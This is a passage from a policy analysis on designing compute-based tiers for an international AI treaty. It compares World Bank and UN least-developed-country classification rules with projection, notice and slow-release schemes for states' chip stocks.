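The Bank adjusts its lines every year for inflation, while the CDP has kept its lines for human assets and vulnerability fixed since 2014. Neither approach works unchanged for compute. If the line rose as fast as the world's stock of chips, a state below it that grew at the average rate would never cross it, however many chips it added. If the line never rose, a state with a tenth of the necessary chips and growth of 2.5 times a year would cross it in two and a half years, and the upper tier would soon include states it was not meant for.

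The US country cap was fixed at the performance of 50,000 H100s, so it allows fewer chips as each chip does more work. CSIS shows it shrinking to about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,000 of the GB300. Those counts exaggerate the problem, because the permitted performance stays the same. The cap does shrink as a share of the world total. It equalled about 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and would equal about 0.04% by the end of 2027 if that total kept growing 2.6 times a year.

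By contrast, companies in the capped countries that had a special authorisation were given a ceiling that rose each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 the year after that. The ceiling grew by a factor of 2.7 in the first year, about as fast as the world's compute, and by less than a fifth in the second. BIS set no country allocations for later years because, it said, security needs and the AI industry were changing.

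A published schedule of this kind suits a treaty better than an index or a fixed number, because governments could plan around it and the body in charge could reconsider it every two years or so. The treaty would need a default for when members cannot agree on the next step. Keeping the old line is safer, since it errs towards more duties, and it would also push the states that benefit from a higher line to negotiate.

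### The reference date and the cut-off

The Bank's groups start six months after the data year ends and last for a year. A country that crosses a line on the last day of a data year therefore waits six months for its new group, and one that crosses a day later waits 18 months. If AI tiers followed the same schedule and a state's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its compute would be between 1.6 and 4 times the line when its duties started.

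The same calculation works for any timetable. The longest possible delay is the time between the reference date and the start of the duties, plus the time between two rounds. With quarterly rounds and a three-month lag, the state would be between 1.3 and 1.6 times the line when its duties began. To keep it no more than 20% over the line, the lag and the interval together could last no longer than about ten weeks. Chip makers take one to three months after each quarter just to report their sales, so no timetable based on public statistics could meet that limit.

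So a treaty needs some way to collect information between rounds. The EU's two-week notice is one. A state growing at this rate would be less than 4% over the line when its notice arrived. However, a developer knows how much compute it is using, while a government may not know what is in the data centres on its territory and would first have to pass a law making their operators report. Some of this has begun. The Vanguard USA reports that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes monthly reports by American-owned recipients of chips in five countries, including Malaysia.

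### One state under four rules

Suppose the line for the upper tier is 100 units, each of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A state holds 70 units at the end of 2026 and its stock grows 2.5 times a year. After t years it holds

70 × 2.5^t

This reaches 100 at t = 0.39, in late May 2027. The state holds about 111 units on 1 July 2027 and about 277 a year later.

Under the World Bank rule, the body classifies the state on 1 July 2027 using the figure for the end of 2026, which is 70, and puts it in the lower tier for a year. On 1 July 2028 it uses the figure for the end of 2027, which is 175, and moves the state up. The higher tier's duties therefore start 13 months after the state crossed the threshold. In those 13 months the state has enough compute for more than seven training runs the size of Grok 4's.

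Under the CDP rule, the body reviews states every three years and averages three years of data. Even with perfect figures up to the end of 2026, it would average 11, 28 and 70 in early 2027 and get 36. The state would first pass in 2030, with an average of 569 and a stock of about 1,100. It would then need a second pass in 2033 and three years of preparation, so its duties would start in 2036, and no one can predict how many chips it would have by then.

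**Projected figure.** The body multiplies the 70 by 2.5^0.5 to allow for the six months since the end of 2026, gets 111, and moves the state up on 1 July 2027, about six weeks late. If it projected to the end of the tier's year instead, no steadily growing state could cross the line during that year without already being in the higher tier. But any state with more than 25 units at the end of 2026 would move up at once, and one with 26 would have its duties nearly a year before it reached the line.

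**Notice on crossing.** The state counts its own chips, sees that it has reached 100 in late May, and tells the body by early June. Its duties apply from the day it reached 100.

Now suppose that statisticians later revise the 70 to 55 or to 90. Errors this large are not unusual for compute. The table shows when the duties would begin if everyone, including the state itself, had relied on 70 until the revision.

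| True stock at the end of 2026 | Line crossed | World Bank rule | CDP rule | Projected figure | Notice on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | late August 2027 | 10 months late | about 9 years late | 8 weeks early | 14 weeks early |
| 70 | late May 2027 | 13 months late | about 9 years late | 6 weeks late | on time |
| 90 | mid-February 2027 | almost 17 months late | about 9 years late | 20 weeks late | 14 weeks late |

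The World Bank rule has the same outcome in every row because 55, 70 and 90 are all below 100. Neither it nor the CDP's rule gives false alarms here, because both act so late that a growing state has long since crossed the threshold. The other two rules can trigger early, but only by weeks. The stock grows so fast that the revision from 70 to 55 equals only about three months of growth.

False alarms last longer when growth slows. If the same state's stock had grown by 1.5 times a year, it would hold 86 units on 1 July 2027 and cross the threshold in mid-November, so the projection would be 20 weeks early. If its stock had stopped growing, the projection would be wrong indefinitely, because the body would multiply 70 by 1.58 every July and get 111 again. Any state with a constant stock of between 64 and 100 units would stay in the upper tier for the same reason. A projection should use the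 state's own recent growth, and a state should be able to replace the projection with a current count.

Projection also places a state too low when growth comes in jumps. A state with 30 units in December 2026 would be projected to have 47 in July 2027, and would remain in the lower tier even if it opened a site with 100 units that September. A notice would reveal the jump. Because a large site takes up to two years to build, a rule like the EU's, which also covers crossings known in advance, would reveal it well before the site opened.

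The notice depends on the state's honesty and on its knowledge of its own chips. The two rules work best together, with the projection as a check on states that send no notice. In July 2027 the body would presume from its own figure of 111 that the state had crossed the threshold, but a state that held only 87 could rebut this by showing its count. Similarly, the AI Act lets a provider argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk.

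### Applying corrections

Both the Bank and the CDP hold a correction until the next round. That would be a poor rule for compute if rounds were annual, because the corrected figure can also go out of date within a year. Suppose the revision from 70 to 90 arrives on 15 March 2027, when the state already holds about 108 units. A body that acted at once would start the duties about a month after the true crossing, but one that applied the Bank's rule would find in July that 90 is below the line and do nothing until 2028.

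Downward corrections can wait. If the revision from 70 to 55 arrived in September 2027, after a projection had moved the state to the upper tier, it would show that the move came too early. But by then the state would hold just over 100 units, so removing its duties would exempt a state that is above the line.

Retroactive correction works differently for obligations than for money. Past inspections can't be carried out, but a state can later report the large training runs it made while its figure was too low. Collecting these reports would be awkward, though much less so than reclaiming import duties. The EU goes further, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the Commission rejects a provider's argument that its model should be exempt, the extra obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

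### Fast upward and slow downward moves

The CDP's buffers reduce noise in decisions about graduation from the LDC list, but most of them would do harm if applied to entry into an upper AI tier. Averaging would give a figure of 36 for a state that now holds 70. Setting the line 20% higher would delay a fast-growing state's entry by about ten weeks, which is tolerable, but requiring a second reading would delay it by the whole interval between two rounds.

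The same buffers would be useful when a state moves down a tier. A treaty could put a state in the upper tier as soon as it reaches 100 units and release it only after four consecutive quarterly counts below 80. As with the LDC list, the faster move would be the one where delay does more harm. The AI Act has a similar rule. A provider is relieved of the extra duties only once the Commission tells it that its arguments have succeeded, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated for those duties must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

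Slow release also guards against manipulation of the count. A company can rent out a whole data centre without moving any chips, so a state near the line could lower its total in the week of the count and raise it again afterwards. With four quarterly counts, the state would have to go without that compute for most of a year.

How long a state must wait to leave a tier should depend on why it fell below the line. If it has fewer chips than before, it should wait through the four counts. If the old figure was a mistake, it should be able to leave as soon as it proves this, but its duties should continue until then. If the treaty's members have raised the line, it should not have to wait, because they have already decided that a stock of this size no longer matters.

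The main objection to slow release is that it encourages under-reporting. A state might hold 105 units for one month and 70 afterwards. If its tier followed the figures in both directions, the state would have duties for one month. With slow release it would have them for about a year, so hiding that one month would spare it about twelve times as many months of duties. Slow release would also discourage honest corrections, because an official who found a forgotten data centre that pushed the total over the line would subject the government to a year of inspections.

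The objection is strongest for states that stay near the line. A fast-growing state gains little by cheating. If its chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, hiding a fifth of its chips delays the crossing by about three months, and hiding half delays it by nine. By comparison, a country whose income grew 4% a year faster than the line could delay graduation by almost six years by hiding a fifth of its income. Hiding half a country's chips would mean deceiving chip makers, customs offices and satellite image analysts as well as its own statisticians.

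Several changes would make under-reporting less attractive:

- The first duties could be light, such as counting chips and reporting training runs, with inspections later. The US rule of November 2026 gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence. In that time a stock growing 2.5 times a year rises by about a quarter, whereas in the UN's usual three years of preparation it would grow almost sixteenfold.
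- A state that corrects its own figure could be free from any penalty for the old one, and a state that others catch would not be.
- Exporters and chip makers could report their sales directly, so that the total did not depend only on the government it affects.

None of these removes the incentive. A drafter who accepts slow release is relying on outsiders to detect any hidden stock large enough to matter, and the estimates for China show that this is far from certain. If detection proves poor, a shorter release period would be better because it would lead to more honest reporting.

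### When no figure arrives

Carrying an old value forward, as the Bank does, would be dangerous for AI tiers because a state that stopped reporting at 70 would stay at 70 forever. The CDP's modelled estimates have no counterpart for chips. Suspending a state's classification would be worse still, because an unclassified state would have no duties. If a foreign data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the US rule of November 2026 presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review describes the missing information a little more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. A treaty could also count missing data against a state, using the top of the range of outside estimates until the state sends its own count. That would be unfair to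 poor states with weak statistics offices, so the treaty should exempt any state that plainly has too few chips, or too little electricity for them, to be near a tier threshold. The Bank uses the same reasoning to classify North Korea.

### Who may override the result

The Bank allows no override, but Myanmar's scores stayed good while its economy collapsed, which shows why an override would be useful in a treaty. With AI, the surprise is likely to be a state that can do far more than its chips suggest, for instance because its developers have found a much more efficient method or a foreign company has given them a very capable model. The AI Act lets the Commission respond to a similar problem by designating a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

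A treaty could copy this by letting a panel of independent experts move a state to a higher tier. The override should lapse after about six months unless the members confirm it, because governments would be tempted to use it against their rivals. The AI Act relies on a single authority, the Commission, but a treaty body's members might be each other's main competitors.

Moving a state down by override needs more care. Governments at the UN rarely oppose a request to delay graduation, as Bangladesh's extension showed. In an AI agreement, a state's rivals would probably object to almost any exemption, so deadlock is more likely than excessive leniency. The rule that applies during a dispute therefore matters. The equivalent of Tuvalu's long stay on the LDC list would be for a state to keep its duties until the members agree to lift them.

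The members would also have to avoid assigning tiers by friendship. CSIS notes that the US left Poland and the Baltic states out of its top tier despite their strong support for American security policy, and it expected them to resent this. A formula would at least have given them a figure to dispute. But a formula would not have saved the US rule, which ended because a new administration did not want it. A treaty would face the same risk from any member powerful enough to leave.
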